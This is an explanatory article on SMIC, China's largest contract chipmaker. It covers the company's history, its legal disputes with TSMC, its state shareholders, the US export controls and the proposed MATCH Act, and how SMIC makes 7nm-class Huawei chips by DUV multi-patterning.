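# SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, and US export controls

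## What SMIC is and how it developed up to 2020

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation, or SMIC, is the largest contract chipmaker in mainland China. It makes chips that other companies design, in factories in Shanghai, Beijing, Tianjin and Shenzhen. In 2025 it had revenue of $9.33 billion and almost 20,000 employees, and in 2024 it ranked third in the world among contract chipmakers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) leads the industry by a wide margin. TSMC has sued SMIC twice, and many of SMIC's senior people came from TSMC.

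SMIC matters to AI mainly because its customers include Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company that designs the Ascend line of AI chips. US rules bar Huawei from using TSMC's factories, but many of the processors in its best AI chip of 2025 reportedly came from TSMC, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Epoch AI expects the 2026 model to depend much more heavily on SMIC. SMIC's technology and production capacity therefore help determine how much AI computing power China can build for itself.

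### How a foundry makes a chip

SMIC is a foundry. Its customers, such as Huawei and the American firm Qualcomm, design the chips and sell the finished products. SMIC pays for and runs the factories, called "fabs", that make them.

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that in modern fabs is 300mm across. The fab puts circuits on the wafer using lithography, which works a little like printing a photograph. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film and shine light onto it via a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the circuit. The light changes the film where it lands. A chemical developer then washes part of the film away, and an etching step cuts the uncovered pattern into the material underneath. The fab repeats this cycle layer by layer, dozens or even hundreds of times according to *首次公开发行人民币普通股（A 股）股票并在科创板上市招股意向书* (2020), the prospectus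 for SMIC's Shanghai share sale. Finally, a saw cuts the wafer into individual pieces called dies.

Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. SMIC's best machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5nm. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and it has never delivered one to SMIC. A fab without EUV can still make very fine layers by multi-patterning, which builds one layer through several rounds of printing, deposition and etching, but this costs more.

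The chip industry calls each generation of manufacturing process a "node" and names it in nanometres, such as 28nm, 14nm or 7nm. A smaller number means that more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, fit into the same area. The number is a label, and no part of a 7nm chip has to measure 7nm. SMIC lists its 38nm and 40nm processes under "45 nanometer" in its accounts.

Some dies on every wafer fail because a single defect can ruin a circuit. The share that works is called the yield. Epoch AI explains that yield drops exponentially as dies get larger, because defects are spread evenly across a wafer. If a process leaves an average of one defect in every five square centimetres, a phone chip of one square centimetre has about an 82% chance of having no defects, while an AI chip of six square centimetres has about a 30% chance. A foundry can therefore do decent business in phone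 chips with a process that would ruin most of its large AI dies.

### Founding and the lawsuits with TSMC

Richard Chang, who had spent much of his career at Texas Instruments, founded SMIC in April 2000. He registered the company in the Cayman Islands, built its first fabs in Shanghai and hired engineers away from TSMC. Foreign investors supplied much of the early money; Tech Monitor named Goldman Sachs among them.

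SMIC's revenue rose from $50.3 million in 2002 to $365.8 million in 2003, but it had a net loss of a little over $100 million in each year, according to Tech Monitor. By the end of 2003 it could process 49,000 wafers a month, of the older 200mm size, and its customers included Samsung, Infineon, Texas Instruments and Broadcom, according to SMIC's *Amendment No. 6 to the Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2004). The capacity figure included a fab in Tianjin that SMIC was buying from Motorola in exchange for shares. SMIC listed in New York and Hong Kong in March 2004, and the company received about $1 billion from the offering, according to SMIC (2005).

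TSMC had by then sued SMIC, alleging that it had infringed TSMC's patents and taken its trade secrets. Under a settlement in January 2005, SMIC agreed to pay $175 million over six years, and each company licensed the other's patents until the end of 2010. TSMC also agreed not to sue over a listed set of alleged misappropriations, but it did not license SMIC to use the secrets (TSMC, 2005).

That last condition led TSMC to sue again in California in August 2006, this time for breach of the settlement as well as theft of trade secrets. According to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*, TSMC accused SMIC of copying its documents down to the typographical errors and using the contents in processes of 0.13 micron (130nm) and smaller. The trial opened in September 2009, and the jury found SMIC liable on 61 of 65 claims.

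SMIC settled within days, before the court could set damages. It agreed to pay $200 million over four years, in addition to the $135 million TSMC said it had already received under the 2005 deal. In return, TSMC dropped its claim to the last $40 million or so of the earlier settlement. SMIC also gave TSMC about 1.79 billion new shares, roughly 8% of the company, and a warrant to buy more (SMIC, 2009). The cash from both settlements, $335 million, was nearly as much as SMIC's entire revenue for 2003. Taiwan Today reported that Taiwanese officials objected to the share transfer, and that TSMC replied it wanted the stock only to preserve the value of its secrets and might sell it.

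Chang resigned as chief executive on the day of the settlement. The company said he left "to pursue other personal interests". Sources told Taiwan Today that the reasons were the lawsuit and SMIC's losses of $800 million over seven years. His successor was David N.K. Wang, who had run the Asian business of the American chip-equipment maker Applied Materials and was on good terms with TSMC.

Wang lasted less than two years. SMIC's chairman, Jiang Shangzhou, died in June 2011, and days later shareholders voted Wang off the board. Wang's supporters then struggled for control with those of the chief operating officer, Simon Yang, and both men ended up leaving the company. In August 2011 the board made Tzu-Yin Chiu, another former TSMC manager, chief executive.

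### The state as shareholder

By then the Chinese state was SMIC's largest investor. Datang, a state-owned telecoms equipment group, had agreed to buy a stake in the company in November 2008, when SMIC was losing money and the second TSMC suit was still pending. In June 2014 China's State Council published a plan for the chip industry, and the government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, to buy stakes in chip companies. The Big Fund agreed to buy shares in SMIC in February 2015.

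At the end of 2019, Datang held 17.00% of SMIC's shares and the Big Fund held 15.76%. SMIC told investors that it had no controlling shareholder because neither holder could appoint a majority of the 14 directors and the two did not act in concert. That may well be right under company law, but both holders belong to the Chinese state, and together they owned almost a third of the company.

In May 2020 two state funds, a second Big Fund and one belonging to the city of Shanghai, also put roughly $2 billion into SMIC South, the subsidiary that owns the company's most advanced fab. This spared the parent company from paying the full cost of the plant. SMIC budgeted $9.06 billion for a production line of 35,000 wafers a month, including $7.33 billion for buying and installing equipment.

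### Reaching 14nm

SMIC began volume production at 28nm in 2015. In June of that year it formed a research company in Shanghai with Huawei, Qualcomm and imec, a Belgian chip research institute, to develop the 14nm node. Imec knew the process technology, and Huawei and Qualcomm, as chip designers, could explain what a customer would need from it.

Moving from 28nm to 14nm is hard because the transistor changes shape. In older chips it lies flat. At 14nm, foundries use the FinFET, whose current-carrying channel stands up from the silicon like a fin, so the gate that switches it on and off can surround it on three sides.

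In late 2017 SMIC hired Liang Mong-song, who had already made that step elsewhere. Liang had spent 17 years at TSMC before moving to Samsung, where he reportedly played a key role in beating TSMC to this generation, according to DigiTimes. TSMC sued him for allegedly passing its secrets to Samsung, and a court kept him from working at Samsung until 2016. He joined SMIC as co-chief executive alongside Zhao Haijun, who had succeeded Chiu earlier in the year. Liang brought some 200 engineers with him, according to Zafar's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*.

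SMIC started production at 14nm in the last quarter of 2019. Sales of 14nm chips that year were only 57 million yuan (about $8 million), or 0.29% of revenue. Even the 28nm business had falling sales and a negative gross margin, because the world had too many 28nm factories.

SMIC set out in its prospectus how far behind this left it:

| Node | TSMC in volume production | SMIC in volume production |
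|---|---|---|
| 28nm | 2011 | 2015 |
| 16nm / 14nm | 2015 | 2019 |
| 10nm | 2016 | not reached |
| 7nm | 2018 | not reached |

SMIC was four years behind TSMC at both 28nm and 14nm, so it had kept pace without narrowing the gap. By the time it reached 14nm, TSMC had two newer generations on sale and a third, 5nm, due in 2020. Funding partly explains the gap. SMIC spent 22% of its 2019 revenue on research and development, compared with 9% at TSMC, but TSMC's revenue was eleven times larger, so its research budget was more than four times SMIC's.

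The US restrictions on SMIC began in September 2020, so they cannot have caused any of this lag. Before then, the US government had pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling SMIC an EUV system, which SMIC had ordered in 2018 for $120 million and never received. But a 14nm process does not need EUV.

### From New York to Shanghai

In May 2019 SMIC announced that it would leave the New York Stock Exchange, citing low trading volume and the cost of maintaining the listing. The announcement came within days of the US decision to put Huawei on its Entity List, the register of organisations that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. Many observers connected the two events, but SMIC did not.

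SMIC next sold shares on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. It planned to raise 20 billion yuan: 40% for the new fab, 20% for research and 40% for working capital. Demand was far higher, and in July 2020 SMIC sold 1.69 billion shares at 27.46 yuan each, raising 46.3 billion yuan ($6.6 billion) before any extra shares that the underwriters could sell. The company now had plenty of money for equipment, but it had warned buyers of the shares that few suppliers worldwide could provide its most important machines and materials, that most were outside China, and that a trade dispute could cut off these supplies.

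### The boardroom dispute of December 2020

By the end of the year that warning had come true in part, and SMIC's leaders disagreed about how to respond. On 15 December the board appointed Chiang Shang-yi as vice chairman. Chiang, then 74, had led research and development at TSMC, where Liang had worked under him. CnTechPost's *SMIC co-CEO offers to resign as company hires former TSMC exec* (2020) reported that Chiang wanted to pursue advanced packaging and chiplets. Chiplets are small dies that a manufacturer joins in one package to do the work of a single large one, which can improve a product without a newer node. Some of SMIC's main shareholders had suggested this approach years before, according to Caixin's *Clash of Two Tech Whizzes Reflects Leading Chipmaker SMIC at Crossroads* (2020), but Liang was set on 7nm and had shown little interest.

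Liang learned of the appointment by telephone six days before the vote. He abstained. Chinese media published a letter in which he told the board he no longer felt respected or trusted and would resign. SMIC confirmed it knew that he wished to leave, subject to conditions. Its shares fell almost 10%, Fortune reported.

The letter is also an unusually frank account of SMIC's technology. Liang wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had completed five generations of development, from 28nm to 7nm, in about three years. He said the 28nm, 14nm, 12nm and "N+1" processes were in mass production; N+1 is SMIC's name for the first process after its 14nm generation. He added that 7nm development was finished and that "risk production", the early runs in which a foundry looks for faults before volume production, could start in April 2021.

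Liang was defending his record, and SMIC's *Annual Report 2020* (2021), published three months later, is more cautious on one point. It lists only the first FinFET generation as in mass production and the second, presumably N+1, as still in risk production. English-language coverage also overstated the letter's claims. Zafar wrote that SMIC had completed the eight hardest technologies for 5nm and 3nm, but in the Chinese text quoted by 李 (2020) in *中芯国际版权力的游戏*, Liang says only that work on them is under way and that full development has to wait for an EUV machine.

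SMIC persuaded Liang to stay by offering what Caixin's *Key Researcher Leaves Chinese Mainland's Leading Chipmaker* (2021) called extra perks. Verdict reported that Chiang left before the end of 2021 to retire to California, while Liang gave up his board seat but remained co-chief executive.

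## The 2020 US listing and the controls on chipmaking tools

On 18 December 2020, three days after the board vote that upset Liang, the US government put SMIC on the Entity List. Suppliers then needed a licence to ship SMIC anything covered by US export rules. In September, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had told some American suppliers that they needed licences for certain shipments to the company.

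The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) gave two grounds for listing SMIC. One was China's doctrine of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian companies help to modernise the armed forces. The other was evidence of dealings between SMIC and "entities of concern" in China's military industry. The notice did not describe the evidence, and SMIC denied any relationship with the Chinese military.

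SMIC got easier terms than most of the 77 organisations and people that BIS listed that day. BIS would presume denial of any licence application for sixty of them, including research institutes of China's state shipbuilding group. For SMIC and ten related companies, it would presume denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below, including EUV technology, and consider everything else case by case.

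SMIC is also on US lists of Chinese military companies, and the US bans Americans from investing in it. The ban has probably had little effect on SMIC, because the company had already delisted from the New York Stock Exchange and raised money in Shanghai.

### Why "uniquely required" left room

Very few machines are used only for advanced chips. A fab must deposit and etch films, clean wafers and check for defects whether it makes 28nm or 7nm chips, and many machine models can be used for both. A supplier could therefore argue that an etching machine was not "uniquely required" at 10nm because SMIC could also use it at 28nm. EUV lithography machines most clearly met the test, but SMIC was already unable to buy them.

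The 10nm threshold also excluded SMIC's 14nm process, then its most advanced in volume production. BIS could still refuse a licence for 14nm equipment, but it had not committed to doing so.

### What governments added from 2019 to 2024

Before the listing, the Netherlands had already kept SMIC from getting an EUV machine by letting ASML's export licence lapse in 2019. No other Chinese company has received an EUV machine either.

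In October 2022 BIS issued rules based on what a factory makes. American suppliers now need a licence to send anything to a Chinese plant that produces logic chips, such as processors, at 16nm or below, or memory chips above certain thresholds. Americans also need a licence to support such a plant, even to service machines it already owns. The rules covered SMIC's 14nm line, which the 2020 listing had left to case-by-case review.

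BIS also controls exports of some tools to all buyers in China, and it expanded that list in October 2023. By October 2025, the list included more than three dozen types of tool used only for advanced production, according to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own countrywide limits in 2023. The Dutch limits stopped ASML from selling China its three best DUV machines, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. These are "immersion" machines, which hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. Two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, can also make 7nm-class chips, but the US required a licence only for sales to a few advanced fabs, such as SMIC South, so other Chinese fabs could keep buying them.

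In December 2024 the US listed more Chinese chip companies, including three that the committee ties to Huawei: SwaySure, SiEn and Pengxinxu. BIS also claimed authority over tools from countries such as South Korea, Malaysia and Israel under the foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to foreign goods that depend on American technology. But it exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, home to the two most important toolmakers outside the US.

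### Licences and tool sales

China bought far more foreign equipment as these controls grew. The committee's October 2025 report examined the sales records of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the US, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The five companies sold $38 billion of equipment and services to chip facilities in China in 2024, which was 66% more than in 2022 and 39% of their worldwide revenue. The total includes fabs that make only simple chips, so it is a poor measure of how much SMIC's advanced lines received.

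Chinese customers bought 26% of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2022 and 70% in 2024. Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the 2050i and 2100i dropped to zero. Buyers seem to have switched to the best model they could still get, and some were probably stocking up in case governments restricted that one too.

The committee also obtained two toolmakers' applications for US licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates:

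| Outcome | Toolmaker A, January 2021 to December 2024 | Toolmaker B, January 2021 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 110 | 39 |
| Denied | 22 | 5 |
| Returned without action | 32 | 13 |
| Still pending | 32 | 9 |
| Total | 196 | 66 |

BIS approved 57% of the combined 262 applications and denied 10%. These approvals are to be expected under a policy of case-by-case review for most equipment, and they don't show that BIS broke its own rule. Critics take them as proof that the listing was weak. The committee called the licensing policy "permissive", but it also wrote that the approved exports were "very likely not" advanced tools. It did not know which items the licences covered or what they were worth.

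The controls affected American companies. Between 2022 and 2024, the three US toolmakers' sales to Chinese companies that were on a US restricted list at the time fell by 56%, to $786 million. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to such companies more than tripled over the same period, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion respectively. Tokyo Electron competes directly with the American firms and may have taken business from them. ASML mostly sells lithography machines, which none of the three US firms makes, so taking business from them can't explain its growth.

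Listing companies one at a time also gave China a chance to shift purchases to companies not yet listed. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already under restriction fell by $900 million, but its sales to the larger group that the US had restricted by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee suspects that newer companies were buying in place of the listed ones. It did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

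All five toolmakers cooperated with the investigation, and the committee says it took their feedback into account. It quoted their executives' public remarks to argue that the companies could do without China. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, had said that excluding China from growth might cause "a temporary hiccup" because customers would build the fabs elsewhere. Rick Wallace of KLA had made a similar point about customers who chose not to invest in China. Neither remark deals with the possibility that Chinese toolmakers would win the lost orders and use the money to improve their products.

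### The MATCH Act

The main proposal for closing these gaps is the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026. It would have US officials identify "chokepoint" tools that China cannot make in volume at a comparable standard, and press allies to restrict their sale throughout China. Senator Ricketts, who sponsors the Senate version, gives DUV immersion machines as an example (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). Restricting those machines would mean that less advanced Chinese fabs could no longer buy the NXT:1980i freely.

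The bill would also cover every SMIC facility, including those that make only older chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the text for a committee session that April, would apply a presumption of denial to equipment going to any of them, replacing the case-by-case review that SMIC has had since 2020. Suppliers would also need licences for servicing, including remote diagnosis, software updates and training. The servicing requirement could matter as much as the limits on sales, because SMIC already owns many foreign machines and has to keep them running.

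If allies did not adopt equivalent controls in time, the Commerce Department would have to impose US controls on their companies. It could do this by restricting the US components in Dutch or Japanese machines. The April text gave allies 240 days. In November, Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) put the deadline at 150 days.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* stresses that no future president, acting alone, could reverse the controls. But the April text would expire after five years, so Congress would have to renew the controls to keep them in force.

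Congress moved in July to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) wrote that Scott's approval was the last one needed, and that negotiators had agreed to require licences for servicing instead of banning it outright (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The bill had not become law by 5 December.

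Dutch politicians object strongly to the MATCH Act. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", Xinhua reported. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Both outlets belong to the Chinese state and have reason to play up a quarrel between allies, but Dutch coverage also shows opposition to the bill. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that members of parliament argue the bill could undermine the technological lead it aims to protect. The Dutch also have money at stake, as ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, Faisal reported.

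### Have sanctions made SMIC stronger?

Many people in the Chinese chip industry think American pressure has helped it. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, quoted observers who consider the switch to domestic chips irreversible, whatever the US does next. SMIC's sales seem to support them, although its profits are less impressive:

| | 2020 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
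|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.91 billion | $9.33 billion | $3.19 billion |
| Profit for SMIC's shareholders | $0.72 billion | about $0.69 billion | $0.43 billion |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 18% | 7% | 13% |

SMIC more than doubled its revenue in five years, but its profit fell slightly. The 2025 profit is an estimate based on the growth rates in a broker's forecast quoted in *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (文, 2026).

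Heavy capital spending is one reason. SMIC spreads the cost of its machines over several years as depreciation, which together with amortisation came to $946 million in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 42% of its cost of sales, according to 凤凰网财经's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). Outside investors in SMIC's subsidiaries, including the state funds that helped pay for the new fabs, also took about a third of the quarter's profit.

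The whole industry was growing, so SMIC's revenue growth alone doesn't show that sanctions helped it. TSMC, which the US did not sanction, increased its revenue from about $45 billion in 2020 to about $122 billion in 2025, a slightly faster rate than SMIC's.

Chinese companies provided a little under two-thirds of SMIC's revenue in 2020 and 90.8% in the third quarter of 2026. SMIC sold about $2.9 billion to them in that quarter, more than in all of 2020.

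Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun attributes much of the recent growth to localisation, as Chinese companies move their orders to Chinese suppliers. He told investors in November that overall demand for chips in computers, cars, industrial equipment and connected devices had barely changed since the previous quarter. Yet the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported that SMIC's revenue from computers and tablets rose 26%, as did its revenue from industry and cars, and that its revenue from connected and wearable devices rose 18%. If those markets were flat, SMIC must have taken orders from competitors or sold more expensive products.

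Sanctions probably encouraged this. A Chinese chip designer that has watched Huawei lose access to TSMC has good reason to find a supplier at home. But the Chinese government has been pushing companies to do so since well before 2020, and Zhao's figures don't distinguish the effect of that policy from the effect of fear of American rules.

The AI boom accounts for another part of the growth. Zhao said orders for AI-related chips had risen faster than SMIC expected. He named power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which do not need a 7nm-class process. Prices and product mix also helped. SMIC shipped 21.4% more wafers than a year earlier, and its revenue per wafer rose about 11%, which accounts for roughly a third of its revenue growth.

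For comparison, the memory maker CXMT was not on the Entity List in October 2025, although US rules did limit its access to advanced tools. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reported that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than seven times that of a year earlier. CXMT attributed the growth to new capacity and a shortage that had pushed up memory prices. Memory is a different business from SMIC's, but CXMT's results show that a Chinese chipmaker could do well in 2026 without being on the Entity List.

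State policy is the oldest of the three. Years before the US restricted SMIC, China's 2015 industrial plan set targets for producing DUV machines domestically by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The House committee estimates that the three rounds of the Big Fund total about $100 billion.

With that support, Chinese toolmakers increased their share of their home market from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023. The timing suggests that export controls helped them find customers. Lithography remains their weakest area. SMIC was reportedly testing a Chinese DUV prototype in 2025, but no Chinese company had a commercially viable machine. In November 2026 Zhao was still worried about slow equipment deliveries, which he blamed on tight supply worldwide.

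SMIC used much of the equipment it could buy to expand its production of older chips. It can now process the equivalent of about 1.1 million 200mm wafers a month, or around 500,000 300mm wafers, roughly twice its capacity at the end of 2020. American officials worry that subsidised Chinese fabs will flood the market for these chips and drive out foreign producers, and in December 2024 the US opened a trade investigation into older chips made in China. SMIC's fabs ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, though part of the demand comes from an AI boom that may not last.

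Sanctions have had a different effect on advanced logic chips. The House committee found that China's capacity and revenue in these chips, mostly SMIC's, had grown only a little between the 2020 listing and October 2025. China's share of the world market was still in the low single digits.

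## How SMIC made 7nm-class phone chips without EUV

The chips SMIC makes for Huawei's phones show how much progress it has made with DUV machines. SMIC has published no roadmap for these processes, so most of what outsiders know comes from analysts who buy a phone, remove the chip and measure it under an electron microscope. TechInsights, a Canadian company, has led this business for decades. SemiAnalysis, an American chip research firm, opened a rival laboratory in Oregon and published its first teardown in June 2026.

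### The first 7nm-class chips

SMIC's first known 7nm-class chip went into the MinerVa bitcoin miner, a computer that repeats one calculation to earn cryptocurrency. TechInsights examined the chip in 2022 and called it the most advanced SMIC product it had seen (*SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*). By then the chip had been shipping for a year, and the first images suggested that SMIC had closely copied TSMC's 7nm process, according to EIS's *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs* (2022). Asia Times found that an American company had advertised the miner as early as April 2021. That date is consistent with Liang's December 2020 letter telling the board that N+1 was in mass production.

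A mining chip is about the easiest product on which to try a new process, because it consists mostly of one small circuit repeated many times and needs little memory. Appuals reported that the MinerVa die measured only 4.6 by 4.2mm, so its area was less than a fifth of a flagship phone processor's. TechInsights considered the chip a possible stepping stone to a true 7nm process, which would also need dense memory cells. The chip was also weak evidence about the effect of sanctions, because SMIC must have done most of the development before the US put it on the Entity List.

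The phone chip that followed was much harder to make. TSMC had made Huawei's flagship processors until US rules stopped it in late 2020. The last of these, the Kirin 9000, used a 5nm process. Huawei then bought Qualcomm chips for its best phones, but export controls limited it to versions without 5G. In August 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro with its own new processor, the Kirin 9000S. TechInsights took the phone apart and found that SMIC had made the chip on its second 7nm-class process, N+2.

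The Kirin 9000S die was slightly larger than the Kirin 9000's, at 107 square millimetres against 105, but it held less. SemiAnalysis's teardown report, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), notes that Huawei used two AI cores in its N+2 chips, down from three in the Kirin 9000, probably to save space.

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told CBS News in April 2024 that the phone showed export controls were working, because its chip was "years behind" American ones (Manners (2024), in *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process*). But Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), writing for SemiAnalysis in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, had already concluded that the sanctions had failed. They rated the Kirin 9000S level with Qualcomm chips that were one to two years old, and considered N+2 a true 7nm process in density.

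Raimondo was right that the chip lagged the best on the market. But the October 2022 rules had set the threshold for logic chips at 16nm, and SMIC was now supplying a more advanced, 7nm-class processor for a mass-market phone.

It seems unlikely that only 10% of the dies worked, as some commentators said. Patel and colleagues heard from sources in China that N+2 had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, roughly twice the rate of TSMC's N5 and N6 processes. At that rate, about 86% of dies the size of the Kirin 9000S would have no defects. A 10% yield would imply a defect rate some 15 times higher. The reported defect rate is hearsay, and a die without defects can still be too slow or use too much power. But Patel and colleagues also pointed to the clean structures in TechInsights' images and the small differences in performance between phones.

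### The 5nm question

Huawei stayed on N+2 for its 2024 phone chips, the Kirin 9010 and 9020. Wccftech reported that SMIC and Huawei had developed a 5nm process but that its yield was too low for commercial use.

In 2025 Huawei launched the MateBook Fold, a folding laptop with a Kirin X90 processor. According to The Standard, many in the industry expected the chip to use SMIC's N+3 process, which they described as equivalent to 5nm. TechInsights examined the chip that June and found that it used N+2, the same 7nm process as the chip in the 2023 phone (*Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology*, 2025).

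N+3 appeared a few months later in the Kirin 9030, which Huawei used in its Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) described the process as a scaled version of SMIC's 7nm technology, with features significantly larger than those of TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes. Ahmad and Wagner's more detailed measurements also put it in the 7nm class. Their colleagues at SemiAnalysis had predicted in 2023 that Huawei and SMIC would have a true 5nm chip in 2025 or 2026, on an N+3 process with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre. N+3 arrived on time, but its density was 113 million transistors per square millimetre.

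### How to print finer lines than the light allows

A lithography machine can only print lines so close together. Engineers state the limit as a half-pitch. The pitch is the distance from one line to the same point on the next, so it includes the gap between them:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. In the best DUV machines it is 1.35, because of the layer of water under the lens. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the mask, the angle of the light and the light-sensitive film. It cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure, and even 0.27 or 0.28 is hard to achieve. At those values, 193nm light gives a half-pitch of about 38 to 40nm, so one exposure prints lines about 76 to 80nm apart. An EUV machine has a wavelength of 13.5nm and an aperture of 0.33. With an easier k1 of 0.4,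 the same formula gives a half-pitch of about 16nm, so the lines can be about 33nm apart.

A fab with only DUV can get below 76nm by self-aligned double patterning:

1. The fab prints a row of lines 80nm apart and etches them into a temporary material, which leaves a row of ridges.
2. It deposits a thin, even film over the tops and sides of the ridges.
3. It etches straight down. This removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides of the ridges.
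4. It dissolves the ridges. Two thin walls remain where each ridge stood, so there are twice as many lines, 40nm apart.
5. It uses the walls as a stencil to etch the layer underneath.

In quadruple patterning, the fab treats those walls as new ridges and repeats steps 2 to 4, which divides the original spacing by four. The method is called "self-aligned" because the film settles against the ridges, so the fab can place the extra lines without lining up a second exposure.

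Ahmad and Wagner measured the wiring in a Kirin 9030 and in a cheap MediaTek phone chip that TSMC made on N6, an improved 7nm process that does use EUV. M0 is the lowest layer of wiring, just above the transistors:

| Layer | Pitch on SMIC N+3 | What N+3 needs with DUV | Pitch on TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 32.5nm | quadruple patterning | about 40nm |
| M1 | 38nm | double patterning | about 57nm |
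| M2 | 40nm | double patterning | about 40nm |
| M3 | 44nm | double patterning | about 40nm |

Double patterning can just barely make the layers with lines 38 and 40nm apart, by halving spacings of 76 and 80nm. M0 is too fine for that, but quadruple patterning can turn lines 130nm apart, which DUV machines print easily, into lines 32.5nm apart. The fins of N+3's transistors are about 32nm apart, and Ahmad and Wagner concluded that SMIC makes them by quadruple patterning from lines 128nm apart. Above M3, the wires are at least 80nm apart, so one exposure is enough.

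### What the extra steps cost

Multi-patterning makes long parallel lines, which the fab has to cut into useful pieces with further exposures. Each exposure needs its own mask and has to be aligned precisely. The gaps between M0 wires on N+3 are about 10nm wide. ASML's newest DUV model can align a wafer to within 1nm, but the Netherlands does not let ASML sell it to China. A model that China could still buy is accurate to 1.6nm, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. An error of that size is about a sixth of the gap.

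The additional exposures also take machine time. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC's 7nm process has more than 60 lithography layers, and assumed that a machine could expose about 165 layers an hour. At that rate, fifteen machines running around the clock could process about 30,000 wafers a month. If a finer process needed 80 exposures, the same machines could process only about 22,000.

Every deposition and etching step can also introduce defects or distort the pattern. Ahmad and Wagner found that the M0 trenches on N+3 narrowed towards the bottom more than those in the layers above. Some narrowing helps the fab fill a trench with copper, but they attributed the degree of narrowing in M0 to the tight spacing.

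Nobody outside SMIC knows how this affects the price of a wafer. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2023 that making 5nm chips without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55% to 60%. Lithography accounts for about 30% of the total cost of such a process, so the total would rise by almost 20%, before counting the extra dies lost to defects. A state that wants its own chips could afford that. According to Heise online, SMIC's N+3 process is probably viable only with subsidies, which is consistent with the estimate if yields are poor.

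### How N+3 compares with its rivals

Analysts compare processes by the number of transistors that fit into a square millimetre. Ahmad and Wagner calculate this from the area of two common circuits, a simple logic gate and a flip-flop, which stores one bit:

| Process | Uses EUV | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | yes | 107.7 |
| SMIC N+3 | no | 113.4 |
| TSMC N5 | yes | about 138 |
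| Intel 18A, densest version | yes | about 183 |
| TSMC N3P | yes | about 224 |

The N3P figure is an industry estimate and may not be based on exactly the same method. Even so, TSMC's recent process is about twice as dense as SMIC's best.

N+3 is 5% denser than TSMC's N6 because its cells, the standard blocks from which designers assemble a chip, are shorter. Transistor gates are 57nm apart on both processes, but SMIC's cells are 228nm tall, compared with 240nm for TSMC's. SMIC saved height partly by placing the contact for each gate directly over the working part of the transistor, which TSMC does not do on N6. Matching a process that uses EUV without having EUV is a real achievement, but it required SMIC to use a more complicated process.

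N+3 also has a finer minimum metal pitch than Intel's newest laptop chips, the Panther Lake processors made on the 18A process (32.5nm against 36nm). This does not make N+3 the better process, because M0 wires only make short connections inside a cell, and a chip's density also depends on the layers above and on the size of the transistors. Intel delivers power through the back of the wafer, which frees space on the front, so it can put the signal wires further apart, though 18A also supports a 32nm pitch. 18A's transistors are of a newer type, in which the gate surrounds the channel on all sides, and about 60% more of them fit into the same area than on N+3.

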